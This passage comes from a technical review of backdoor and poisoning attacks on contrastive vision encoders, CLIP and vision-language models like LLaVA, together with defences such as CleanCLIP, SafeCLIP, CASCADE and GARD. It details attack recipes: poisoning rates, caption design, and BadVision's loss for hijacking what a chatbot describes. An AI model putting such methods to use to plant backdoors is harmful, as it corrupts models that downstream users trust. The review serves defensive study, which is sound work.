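Noisy alignment closes much of the gap to tampering, and all of it with SimSiam. It also worked on other datasets, where the success rates with MoCo v2 and SimSiam, respectively, were 77% and 84% on another set of ImageNet classes, 59% and 52% on STL10, and 43% and 50% on CIFAR-10.

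The comparison also included BLTO, an attack whose trigger another group had optimised for contrastive learning. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded about 99% of the time with every training method. But the trigger also succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on clean encoders, so most of its success comes from acting as an adversarial pattern, not from a backdoor.

### Why the reported rates disagree

The same attack can have very different success rates in different papers. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues' patch succeeded about 9% of the time in the original tests, 5.5% in tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, and 51% in tests by Chen, Gui and colleagues. CorruptEncoder succeeded 96% of the time in one paper and 55% in another, and CTRL succeeded 29% of the time in one and 1% in another. All these tests used a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

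Blurring accounts for some of the decline in CTRL's success rate, because CTRL's faint pattern survives cropping but not blurring. Blurring is a common augmentation that Li and colleagues do not list, but Chen, Gui and colleagues applied it to half the training images. When they left it out on CIFAR-10, CTRL's success rate rose from 11% to 40% with MoCo v2 and from 22% to 81% with SimCLR.

Training length also matters. In Chen, Gui and colleagues' runs, CorruptEncoder reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes over the data, then often declined. They trained for 300 passes and reported the final result rather than the best one. They suspect that the later stages of contrastive training spread vectors more evenly, which weakens the association between the trigger and the class. A provider who trains for longer may therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it exists.

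Neither explanation accounts for the much higher success rates that Chen, Gui and colleagues found for the simple patch. A different target class could be enough to explain them, since Saha and colleagues' results varied widely between classes. A single success rate for a poisoning attack is therefore hard to interpret without the full training recipe.

### Masked image modelling at three points of attack

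Masked modelling does not train an encoder to match two crops of an image. In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether this protects it from backdoors, using MAE and the contextual autoencoder (CAE), which predicts codes for the hidden patches instead of pixels. They compared attackers who poison the pre-training images, tamper with the released encoder (as in BadEncoder), or poison the user's labelled data.

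In every case, they trained only a classifier on top of the encoder, so the fine-tuning problem in Saha and colleagues' test of MAE does not affect these results. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the rate for a clean model in brackets.

| Attack | MAE, CIFAR10 | MAE, CIFAR100 | MAE, STL10 | CAE, CIFAR10 | CAE, CIFAR100 | CAE, STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned downstream labels | 99.6 (10.0) | 98.7 (1.0) | 97.4 (10.0) | 99.6 (11.7) | 98.6 (0.7) | 98.0 (10.0) |
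| Tampering at release | 96.5 (10.0) | 67.6 (1.0) | 99.2 (10.0) | 90.0 (11.7) | 66.3 (0.7) | 95.9 (10.0) |
| Poisoned pre-training images, one patch | 53.0 (50.2) | 19.8 (4.3) | 28.9 (15.1) | 26.6 (28.3) | 8.6 (6.1) | 12.5 (11.7) |
| Poisoned pre-training images, nine patches | 98.9 (57.0) | 19.4 (1.8) | 97.7 (17.5) | 52.0 (34.5) | 14.1 (9.0) | 15.7 (12.5) |

Poisoning the user's labels worked best, but an attacker who can do this can assign the target label directly, and the backdoor affects only that user's system. In the main test, the attacker had also altered half the user's images. When 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR10 images contained a tiny trigger, the attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

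Tampering worked nearly as well on the ten-class tasks if the attacker switched off the masking. With the masking on, the attack on MAE failed and accuracy on STL10 fell to 47%. BadEncoder's loss compares the vectors of the clean and tampered encoders, and with random masking the two no longer process the same patches. Masking does not protect users, since the attacker controls the process and can switch it off.

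Poisoning the pre-training data was much harder. Adding a single patch to each poisoned image, as in Saha and colleagues' attack, raised the attack success rate for MAE above the clean model's by 3 points on CIFAR10 and 14 points on STL10. For CAE, the rate barely rose. The conditions favoured the attacker because the pre-training set had only 20 classes, and poisoned images made up 4.5% of it, or about nine tenths of the target class.

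The attack on MAE succeeded almost every time on the ten-class tasks when each image carried nine copies of the patch. The STL10 result is much stronger evidence than the CIFAR10 result that a masked autoencoder can learn a backdoor from poisoned images, because the clean model assigned 17.5% of the triggered images to the target class on STL10, compared with 57% on CIFAR10.

Shen, He and colleagues think a single trigger patch fails because MAE hides 75% of the image and may hide the trigger too, but this can only be part of the reason. Their 50-pixel-wide trigger overlaps at least 16 of MAE's 16-pixel-wide patches, and random masking would hide all 16 only about 1% of the time. CAE also hides less of the image, 50%, yet it was more resistant to the attack. Several copies of the trigger may make the attack more effective because the network can use a visible copy to predict a hidden one,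 so training favors representing the trigger. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations.

The attack's success also depended on the pattern of the patch. A plain white square had no effect. One coloured patch succeeded 63% of the time on STL10 but never on CIFAR10, although a clean model assigned 58% of the CIFAR10 images with that patch to the target class. The trigger apparently still changed the predictions, but to a class other than the target, as with BadEncoder's misread truck.

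### Supervised and contrastive backdoors inside the network

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, compared how networks learn backdoors with and without labels. In both cases, they added the same kind of faint pattern to 1% of the training images, choosing only images from the target class.

When trained with labels, the network learned the trigger much faster than the classes. The loss on poisoned images fell almost to zero within the first few passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell slowly. The network could give a poisoned image the right label from the trigger alone. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at a similar pace, because the encoder had to learn both the trigger and the object from the same poisoned images.

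This difference affects how well a provider can filter out poisoned images. One filter flags images whose loss falls unusually fast. When it flagged 1% of the CIFAR10 training images, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned ones in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training, barely more than a random choice would.

The vectors also differed: the supervised network placed poisoned images well apart from clean images of the target class, even though both groups got the same label, while in the contrastive encoders the two groups overlapped. Li and colleagues then cut off a SimCLR encoder at four successive depths and trained a classifier on the output at each. Clean accuracy rose with depth, from 64.5% to 72.1%, 79.3% and 83.1%, and so did attack success, from 15.2% to 54.2%, 82.3% and 86.4%. The encoder seems to build its representations of the trigger and the class through the same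 layers.

If so, fine-tuning the encoder to recognise the target class is unlikely to change the features the backdoor depends on. That may be why CTRL largely survived fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, though nobody has tested this explanation.

### Training objective, augmentations or data

The training objective is the most obvious explanation for the differences between methods, but it has the least direct evidence. Jigsaw and RotNet differ from BYOL in both accuracy and objective, and Shen, He and colleagues did not train a contrastive encoder on their 20 classes for comparison. Masked modelling resisted a single patch under conditions that favoured the attacker, but MAE lost most of that resistance when the patch appeared nine times.

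Comparisons with supervised learning don't give a consistent ranking either. In Li and colleagues' 2023 tests on ImageNet-100, the faint pattern had a success rate of 98% against the supervised network and 42% to 48% against the contrastive ones. Chen, Gui and colleagues used Saha and colleagues' patch on the same dataset and found the reverse, with success rates of 25% for supervised learning and 34% to 70% for contrastive learning. On CIFAR-10, the patch was more successful against supervised learning, at 81% compared with 40% to 69% for contrastive learning.

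The evidence that the augmentations matter is stronger, because researchers changed them while keeping the objective the same. Moving a patch to the corner or blurring the images disabled particular triggers. When Chen, Gui and colleagues removed random cropping, the success rate of noisy alignment fell from 82% to 1%, but clean accuracy also fell from 66% to 36%. A provider could not accept that loss of accuracy as part of a remedy, and an encoder that poor might resist a backdoor for other reasons.

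They also ran a test in the opposite direction, letting the attacker choose the pairs that the training matched. On ImageNet-100, the attack then succeeded at least 96% of the time with all four contrastive methods. The ordinary contrastive loss can therefore implant a nearly perfect backdoor if it receives the right pairs, but a poisoner depends on random augmentation to produce those pairs often enough.

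The training data determine what the trigger becomes associated with. When Saha and colleagues put the trigger on 5% of the images from all classes, ten times as many as in the targeted attack, accuracy on triggered images fell by only about 5 points. When the trigger was on one class, raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 1% increased MoCo v2's false positives from 461 to 1,683, while a rate of 0.05% had almost no effect. BYOL's count ranged from 289 to 3,682 depending on the class and trigger, a larger difference than that between the average counts for BYOL and Jigsaw.

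For methods that match copies of an image, the augmentations and the data therefore explain most of the known variation. The choice among MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam and SimCLR has little consistent effect across attacks. The difference in objective between these methods and masked modelling probably does matter. Measuring how much would require training both types of model on the same poisoned images, with the same network and similar clean accuracy, and testing both with the encoder frozen.

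## CLIP and poisoned image-caption pairs

With unlabelled images, an attacker can link a trigger to a class only through photographs that already show that class. CLIP learns from images and their captions, and an attacker who posts an image online can also write its caption. To link a small patch to bananas, the attacker pastes the patch on unrelated photographs and captions each one as a banana, so the caption works much like a label.

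### What a caption adds

Li and colleagues' model of a triggered image's vector, a blend in which the trigger has weight $\alpha$, helps to explain why this is easier. Let $g(c)$ be the text encoder's vector for the false caption $c$. The similarity that CLIP's training tries to raise is then

$$f(x \text{ with } r)^\top g(c) = (1-\alpha)\, f(x)^\top g(c) + \alpha\, f(r)^\top g(c).$$

The photographs have nothing to do with bananas, so the first term is small and hard to raise for all of them. The encoder can raise the second term for every poisoned pair at once by moving the trigger's vector towards the caption's and giving the trigger more weight. With a false caption, a trigger that outweighs the rest of the picture therefore helps the attack, whereas in image-only training a trigger could be too strong for the attack to work.

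Measurements on a poisoned CLIP model fit this account. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) compared 500 photographs with triggered copies of them. The distances they report correspond to an average cosine similarity between photograph and copy of 0.80 in a clean model and 0.19 in the poisoned one.

Training could also match a poisoned image to its false caption by moving the caption's vector towards the image's, without corrupting the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, therefore use many different captions that mention the target, so that moving the poisoned images' vectors is easier than moving the vectors of all the captions.

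Captions seem to help the attacker even when they are accurate. Bansal and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of three million image-caption pairs by adding a patch to 1,500 photographs whose captions already mentioned bananas, and the attack succeeded 84% of the time. Saha and colleagues ran a comparable attack on MoCo v2, which trains without captions. It succeeded 9% of the time at ten times the poisoning rate, though they used a different dataset and only about 650 poisoned images.

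### Three hundred pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis were the first to study backdoor attacks on image-text models. They trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million captioned web images, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. The trigger was a checkerboard patch that covered less than 1% of the image. They paired the images containing the trigger with captions from the dataset that named the target class, so the attacker did not need to know which prompts a user would later write for zero-shot classification.

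With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on clean images. A different attack in the same paper used only three poisoned pairs in three million (0.0001%) and succeeded 40% of the time. It uses no trigger and makes the model misclassify one particular image.

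Bansal and colleagues used the same dataset and type of encoder but measured much higher success rates of 95% with 75 poisoned pairs and 98% with 300. Their false captions were sentences such as "a photo of a banana", which closely resemble the prompts people write for zero-shot classification. They also trained for 64 passes over the data instead of 30, and always used bananas as the target. Any of these differences could contribute to the higher rates, and neither paper tests them separately.

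Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the dataset. To save computing time, they didn't measure the attack success rate but how similar the vectors of triggered images were to each other. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 to three million pairs, but with 75 it weakened in datasets of more than a million. Within this range, the number of poisoned pairs therefore mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues later found for language models. But three million pairs is less than 1% of the 400 million on which Radford and colleagues trained the original CLIP.

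Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters, worked on some models with five million, and worked consistently at 30 million. With fewer than about 300 poisoned pairs, placing the patch in the same corner every time worked better than placing it randomly. With more pairs, random placement gave a much stronger backdoor, which also worked wherever the patch appeared in a test image.

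### Zero-shot use and trained classifiers

The 50% figure applies only to zero-shot use. Carlini and Terzis also trained linear classifiers on the image vectors of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found, without establishing why, that a model could be vulnerable in zero-shot use even when the linear classifier was not.

Bansal and colleagues used five times as many poisoned pairs and found that the backdoor did mostly transfer. Their patch attack succeeded 99.9% of the time in zero-shot use and 89.8% of the time with a linear classifier trained on clean ImageNet images.

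Another of their measurements may explain why the backdoor can work differently in zero-shot classification and with a linear classifier. In the poisoned model, the vectors of triggered images were far from those of real photographs of bananas, with an average similarity of about 0.25. The poisoned pairs had pulled triggered images towards sentences about bananas, which are what zero-shot classification compares images with. A linear classifier learns the banana class from photographs, and nothing in the attack pulls triggered images towards those. BadEncoder avoids this problem by pulling triggered images towards the vector of a real photograph of the target. The distance from real photographs is a plausible but untested explanation, and the 89.8% result shows that a linear classifier can pick up the backdoor despite that distance.

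### Other datasets, retrieval and captioning

In their review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) write that Carlini and Terzis achieved success rates above 90% and showed transfer across tasks. But in the original paper, Carlini and Terzis report a success rate of about 50% for their main result, and all their tests involve classifying images into ImageNet's classes.

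Those tests show limited transfer. The attacker poisoned captioned web images, and the backdoor worked in a classifier for a separate dataset that the attacker had not touched. But the classifier's classes included the one named in the poisoned captions.

If the user's list lacks that class, the backdoor would probably act as an untargeted one, as it did in Li and colleagues' image encoder. Neither Carlini and Terzis nor Bansal and colleagues tested this for CLIP.

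A backdoor's high success rate in zero-shot classification doesn't show how often triggered images would appear in search results. Both tasks use the same image-text similarities, but classification ranks class sentences by their similarity to an image, while retrieval ranks images by their similarity to a phrase the user types. Suppose a triggered photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a banana" and at most 0.20 with any other class sentence. Zero-shot classification will label it a banana. But if a thousand real photographs of bananas have a similarity of 0.35 with the same sentence, a search using that sentence will return all of them before the dog.

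Some captioning systems learn to turn CLIP's image vector into a sentence. Like the linear classifier, they learn from real photographs, so they would probably inherit the backdoor in some cases and not in others. The experiments on poisoned captions described here give good evidence that the backdoor transfers to a new set of images when the target class is on the user's list, but little evidence beyond that.

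### Fine-tuning on clean pairs, and CleanCLIP

A user who downloads a poisoned CLIP model may keep training it on clean image-caption pairs, for example to adapt it to a new subject. Bansal and colleagues tested whether this removes the backdoor. They poisoned 1,500 of three million pairs, trained the model from scratch, then fine-tuned both encoders for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs.

They compared three training objectives. The first is CLIP's ordinary loss. The second trains each encoder on its own, by matching an image with an altered copy of itself, as SimCLR does, and a caption with a reworded copy. CleanCLIP, their proposed remedy, adds the two:

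$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{separate}}$$

Both weights are 1 by default. The table gives attack success rates and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. The success rates exclude images from the target class.

| Trigger | Before fine-tuning | CLIP's loss only | Separate losses only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.9 | 10.5 |
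| Faint noise over the whole image | 99.5 | 99.0 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.2 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Patch, with true captions | 83.6 | 70.1 | 0.9 | 11.1 |
| Clean accuracy (range) | 18.3–19.3 | 17.8–18.5 | 11.1–13.4 | 18.1–19.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs updated all the weights but left three of the four backdoors almost intact, whereas fine-tuning the image encoder as a classifier on labelled ImageNet photographs reduced all four to almost zero. The model has already learned to match clean images with captions, so fine-tuning on clean pairs presumably requires little change, and no clean pair contradicts the link between the trigger and bananas. This agrees with the explanation suggested for language models.

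Bansal and colleagues argue that the separate losses work because they teach each encoder about its own kind of data, which breaks the false link between trigger and caption. But the clean images do not contain the trigger, so these losses never act on that link directly. Part of the effect is probably general forgetting, since the model also lost about a third of its accuracy when trained with the separate losses alone. Bansal and colleagues accept that forgetting plays a part in that case. Training on altered copies may also make the encoder less sensitive to small changes of any kind. After CleanCLIP, the similarity between photographs and copies with the trigger added rose from 0.19 to about 0.72.

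CleanCLIP also protected a linear classifier trained on the repaired encoder. The classifier assigned the attacker's class to 3.7% of the triggered images, down from 89.8% before the repair, and its accuracy stayed at 40%.

How well the remedy works depends on how much clean data the user has and where it comes from. With 10,000 or 50,000 clean pairs, the noise patch still succeeded about half the time, although the faint noise and the warping had almost stopped working. With 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO, a different collection of captioned images, the patch succeeded 29% of the time and clean accuracy fell from 19% to 15%.

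These models are weak by the standards of the original CLIP, so Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's released ResNet-50 version, which was trained on 400 million pairs. They fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The attack then succeeded 94.6% of the time, and clean accuracy was 58.4%. CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs lowered the attack's success rate to 17% and clean accuracy to 57%. This shows that CleanCLIP works on a strong model. Because they added the poison after pre-training, the experiment doesn't show whether 1,500 poisoned pairs among the original 400 million would have created the backdoor.

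### Keeping suspect pairs apart during pre-training

CleanCLIP's combined loss does not help a provider who applies it during pre-training on the poisoned data. When Bansal and colleagues tried this, the three attacks with false captions still succeeded at least 88% of the time. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) proposes SafeCLIP, which tries to stop the model from ever matching a poisoned image with its caption.

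SafeCLIP first trains each encoder for five passes on its own kind of data alone, either images or text. If a poisoned pair combines a cat photograph containing a trigger with a caption about planes, the photograph ends up near other photographs of cats and the caption near other sentences about planes. To roughly align the two encoders, SafeCLIP then makes one pass over all pairs with CLIP's ordinary loss, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This pass brings most true pairs somewhat closer together but is too weak to implant the backdoor.

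SafeCLIP then measures the similarity of every image with its caption and fits two overlapping bell curves to the similarities. Pairs with a probability above 90% of belonging to the curve with the higher average similarity form the safe set. SafeCLIP then applies CLIP's loss only to the safe set and uses the other pairs to train the two encoders separately. After every pass through the data, it measures the similarities again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data. On a dataset of one million pairs, the first safe set held 11% of the data, and the share of poisoned pairs in it was 0.000375%, down from 0.05%.

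The attack success rates below are percentages for CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, trained on three million image-caption pairs. Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the pairs for the patch trigger and 0.15% for the other triggers.

| Trigger | Ordinary training | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 0 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 100 | 0.3 |
| Slight warping of the image | 96 | 0 |
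| Patch, with true captions | 58.3 | 0 |

SafeCLIP hardly changed clean accuracy. On ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy fell from 19.4% to 18.2%, while linear-classifier accuracy rose from 33.2% to 34.3%. Across ten datasets, average zero-shot accuracy rose by 0.9 points and average linear-classifier accuracy by 0.5 points. SafeCLIP adds about 30% to the training time. An earlier defence, RoCLIP, which pairs each image with the most similar caption from a random pool, also stopped nearly all the attacks on this dataset but lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

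Yang and colleagues also considered an attacker who puts triggers on images of the target class and keeps the captions correct, hoping the image-only part of training will pick up the trigger. At poisoning rates up to 0.15%, the attack never worked against a linear classifier on the finished encoder.

Yang and colleagues report that when 0.5% of pairs were poisoned, SafeCLIP could no longer separate most of them after the warm-up. The patch attack still failed at that rate on MSCOCO, which has only 80,000 pairs, so a backdoor does not always succeed when the initial separation is weak. An attacker would need two million poisoned pairs to reach 0.5% of a dataset the size of the original CLIP's, so this limit is less worrying for large web collections than for small ones. A more practical restriction is that only the model's provider can use SafeCLIP, not someone who downloads the finished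 model.

### Testing captions for poison

Pairs can also be filtered before training, most obviously by using a clean CLIP model to discard those whose image and caption do not match. However, many clean pairs from the web also match poorly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, tested this filter on three million pairs, of which 0.5% were poisoned by one of nine attacks. Catching every poisoned pair meant discarding 46% of the clean ones on average, or 62% with SafeCLIP's method of separating the pairs.

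Their own method, CASCADE, relies on the similarity among poisoned captions, which all describe the same target. It first treats the 100 pairs whose images and captions match least as known examples of poison, and sets aside well-matched pairs as clean. It then gives each remaining caption $t$ a score, $A(t)$, equal to 1 minus the caption's average similarity to the 100 examples. A low score means that the caption resembles the poison.

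CASCADE then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that judges a new case by its rank among known ones. If $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{100}$ are the scores of the known examples, each computed against the other 99, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \alpha_i \ge A(t)\}}{101}.$$

Suppose a caption about a harbour scores higher than all but three of the 100 examples. Then $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04. With a threshold of 0.05, CASCADE accepts the pair as clean, because a poisoned caption would rarely be so unlike the rest. In theory, the method accepts at most 5% of the poisoned pairs at this threshold. This guarantee may not hold exactly, because it requires the examples to be typical of the poisoned pairs, and CASCADE selects them for being extreme.

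In the tests, CASCADE had to discard only 5.8% of the clean pairs on average to catch every poisoned one. Filtering the training data lowered the average attack success rate on ImageNet from 80% to 0.1%, and clean accuracy from 58.9% to 58.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on only three million pairs reaches about 19% accuracy, so these models presumably started from OpenAI's pre-trained CLIP. If so, the results concern poison in fine-tuning data more than poison in pre-training data.

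CASCADE was least accurate against attacks with true captions and against BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its trigger so that triggered images already resemble the target. To catch every poisoned pair from BadCLIP, CASCADE had to discard 15% of the clean pairs. Chen, Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how CASCADE works, optimises the trigger in a similar way and writes varied descriptions of the target instead of using templates. Against this attacker, the share of clean pairs discarded rose from 5.8% to 11.4%. CASCADE also requires a clean CLIP model, which the first provider to train on a new collection may not have.

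### Repairing released models

Several newer methods, like CleanCLIP, try to repair a model that is already poisoned. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues aim to make fine-tuning more efficient by choosing clean data to suit the backdoor. They run images through both the poisoned CLIP and a segmentation model, which divides a picture into objects. If CLIP detects an umbrella and the segmentation model doesn't, for example, the image may contain a trigger. The user then fine-tunes CLIP on clean pairs weighted toward the affected labels.

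In a model trained on three million pairs, the method detected 87% to 90% of the triggers in tests with 500 or 1,000 triggered images. The user must have some triggered images, which CleanCLIP does not require. The fine-tuning sets are the same size as Bansal and colleagues' (100,000 pairs for this model and 250,000 for a CLIP trained on 400 million), so any gain in efficiency must come from choosing the data better rather than from using less.

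*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest comparison. They put six backdoors into OpenAI's CLIP models and tested five methods for removing them, including plain fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss and Perturb and Recover, a fine-tuning method by Singh, Croce and Hein. They also tested InverTune, by Sun and colleagues, which tries to identify the attacker's target and reconstruct the trigger before removing the backdoor.

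The table shows attack success rates in per cent for the version with a ViT-B/32 vision transformer. The first number in each cell is from the main test, in which plain fine-tuning, Perturb and Recover, and CleanCLIP used 500,000 image-caption pairs and InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet images. The second is from a test in which every method used the same 20,000 ImageNet images. GARD used those 20,000 images in both tests.

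| Attack | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | Perturb and Recover | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 99.9 | 44.1 / 99.7 | 31.5 / 99.8 | 41.2 / 98.0 | 6.1 / 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Blended noise | 99.9 | 75.7 / 90.1 | 0.1 / 33.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 2.0 / 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Faint signal pattern | 99.6 | 22.8 / 93.2 | 8.0 / 91.0 | 43.2 / 80.1 | 9.9 / 9.6 | 0.9 |
| BadEncoder | 99.4 | 0.1 / 5.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 25.7 | 0.5 / 7.1 | 0.1 |
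| BadCLIP | 99.9 | 89.6 / 99.9 | 77.5 / 99.9 | 19.6 / 99.9 | 4.7 / 4.2 | 0.8 |
| BadVision | 99.6 | 38.1 / 82.9 | 18.4 / 80.8 | 11.8 / 77.7 | 55.7 / 52.2 | 0.6 |

The results for plain fine-tuning extend Bansal and colleagues' finding to a much stronger model. With 20,000 images, five of the six backdoors still worked more than 80% of the time. With 500,000 pairs, most were clearly weaker, but only BadEncoder's was gone. As in Shen and colleagues' experiments with BERT, a large amount of clean data weakens a backdoor, but here the kind of images changed along with the number, so the effect isn't due to quantity alone. BadEncoder's backdoor was the easiest to remove, as it mostly was when users fine-tuned the encoder as a classifier.

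BadCLIP's backdoor was the most persistent, with an attack success rate of about 90% after plain fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, in both the vision transformer and a ResNet-50. Its trigger is already close to the target before the attacker changes any weights, so the model may have to learn little, which may leave little for fine-tuning to undo. As with TransTroj, part of the success could come from the trigger acting as an adversarial example. BadCLIP++ (2026), which describes a later attack, also reports that its backdoor persists under fine-tuning.

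InverTune did well except against BadVision, whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. InverTune looks for the attacker's target by optimising a patch and checking which class the patch produces. Wang, Cai and colleagues tested this step on a BadCLIP model, and it correctly identified the target as "banana". When they replaced the patch trigger with one that covered the whole image, InverTune identified the target as "screen" and removed the wrong association.

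GARD defends an encoder without trying to identify the attacker's target. For each clean image, it searches for a faint change to the whole picture and a small patch that move the image's vector as far as possible. It then trains the encoder to give the altered images the same vectors as the originals, while CLIP's ordinary loss keeps images matched with text. Both kinds of change are necessary. Without the patches, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time, and without the whole-image changes, the BadVision attack succeeded 36.6% of the time.

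With the vision transformer, clean accuracy was 60% to 63% before the GARD repair and 58% to 62% after it. The ResNet-50 sometimes lost more accuracy. With the simple patch, for example, it fell from 58.9% to 53.4%. Two attacks that GARD's developers designed to evade it succeeded less than 1% of the time. GARD still needs a fair amount of clean data. When it had only 1,000 images, BadVision succeeded 88% of the time and BadCLIP 15%.

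Most of these figures for rival methods come from researchers who were presenting their own, and they do not always agree. Chen, Li and colleagues measured a 90% success rate for BadCLIP on a ResNet-50 after CleanCLIP, while Wang, Cai and colleagues measured 20%. For the simple patch, the two groups measured 17% and 22% respectively. CleanCLIP's effectiveness against an optimised trigger therefore seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up, such as the clean data and how the attacker planted the backdoor.

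## Backdoored vision encoders inside vision-language models

CLIP's image encoder also supplies the visual input for chatbots that answer questions about pictures. A backdoored encoder in a classifier can only cause a wrong label from a fixed list, but a vision-language model writes free text, so a backdoor in its encoder could in principle make it misdescribe an entire scene.

### How the parts fit together

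A typical vision-language model has three parts. The vision encoder turns an image into vectors. A small network called the connector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then uses them and the user's question to write an answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a common test model, joins a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters. According to *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), the connector in LLaVA-1.5-7B has two layers and passes on 576 vectors per image.

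Developers often take the encoder and the language model from third parties, which *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as a way for a backdoor to enter. They then train the connector, and often the language model too, but many freeze the encoder, leaving it exactly as its supplier released it. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, give LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 as examples and explain that the encoder is frozen because further training might make it worse. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) also describes a frozen CLIP encoder as typical. The encoder was also frozen in the tests where BadEncoder did best.

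### How BadVision alters the encoder

Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, changes only the encoder. The attacker has a clean copy of it, 5,000 unrelated photographs and a target image, but knows nothing about the model that will use the encoder.

This attacker has a harder task than BadEncoder's attacker. To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to get a triggered image's vector onto the target class's side of a boundary. A language model receives much more detailed output from the encoder, more than 40,000 numbers according to Liu and Zhang, and the attacker wants that output to convey the target image's objects, colours and background. Poisoned image-caption pairs were not precise enough for this. When Liu and Zhang tried two poisoning attacks on smaller CLIP encoders, the average similarity between triggered images and the target rose from 0.232 to 0.265 at best.

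BadVision works in two steps. The attacker first leaves the encoder unchanged and searches for a faint pattern that moves the vectors of all images towards the target's. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker then fixes this pattern as the trigger and fine-tunes the encoder. One term of the loss keeps the vectors of ordinary images in place, exactly as in BadEncoder. With $f$ as the clean encoder, $f'$ the tampered one, $D$ the photographs, $T(x)$ a triggered image and $r$ the target image, the other main term is

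$$L_e = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(T(x)),\, f(r)\big).$$

$L_e$ pulls triggered images towards the target's vector. That vector comes from the clean encoder and stays fixed during training, so BadVision does not need BadEncoder's separate term to keep it fixed. In a test with only these two loss terms, searching for a trigger raised the similarity of triggered images to the target from 0.66 to 0.81.

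### What the assembled models wrote

Liu and Zhang tested a large CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B and EVA, an encoder trained by masked modelling, in MiniGPT-4. They asked the models to caption 10,000 triggered images from five datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main content of the target image, such as a cat lying on a rug. The table gives the range over the five datasets.

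| Model | Attack | Similarity of triggered images to the target | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP) | Faint adversarial pattern, clean encoder | 0.52–0.63 | 10–53 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP) | BadEncoder | 0.58–0.59 | 0–4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP) | BadVision | 0.85–0.86 | 100 |
| MiniGPT-4 (EVA) | Faint adversarial pattern, clean encoder | 0.53–0.55 | 0–3 |
| MiniGPT-4 (EVA) | BadEncoder | 0.72 | 99–100 |
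| MiniGPT-4 (EVA) | BadVision | 0.76–0.77 | 98–99 |

BadEncoder failed in LLaVA because it ruined the encoder, leaving the model unable to caption even ordinary images. Liu and Zhang suspect that LLaVA's CLIP encoder has too little capacity to learn the backdoor and still work normally.

The adversarial pattern is an approximate baseline, since it is about as faint as BadVision's trigger but is not the same pattern. Its 53% success rate on the VizWiz dataset is hard to reconcile with the model's caption score, which only fell from 83.2 to 81.0. The score should have roughly halved if half the captions had described the attacker's image, so the test for success may have been lenient. For BadVision, the two measures agree (see the next table).

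The caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people. GQA and VQAv2 consist of questions about images and are scored by accuracy in per cent. POPE consists of questions about whether a particular object is in the picture and is scored by F1, which is low if the model misses objects that are there. Each cell gives the scores for the clean encoder, the tampered encoder, and the tampered encoder with the trigger.

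| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 / 86.6 / 1.6 | 74.0 / 70.0 / 5.2 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 / 67.1 / 0.6 | 58.7 / 55.3 / 4.4 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 / 79.3 / 1.8 | 57.1 / 50.2 / 6.0 |
| GQA | 62.3 / 61.7 / 34.4 | 31.7 / 37.2 / 27.0 |
| VQAv2 | 78.5 / 78.4 / 35.1 | 26.8 / 29.0 / 25.6 |
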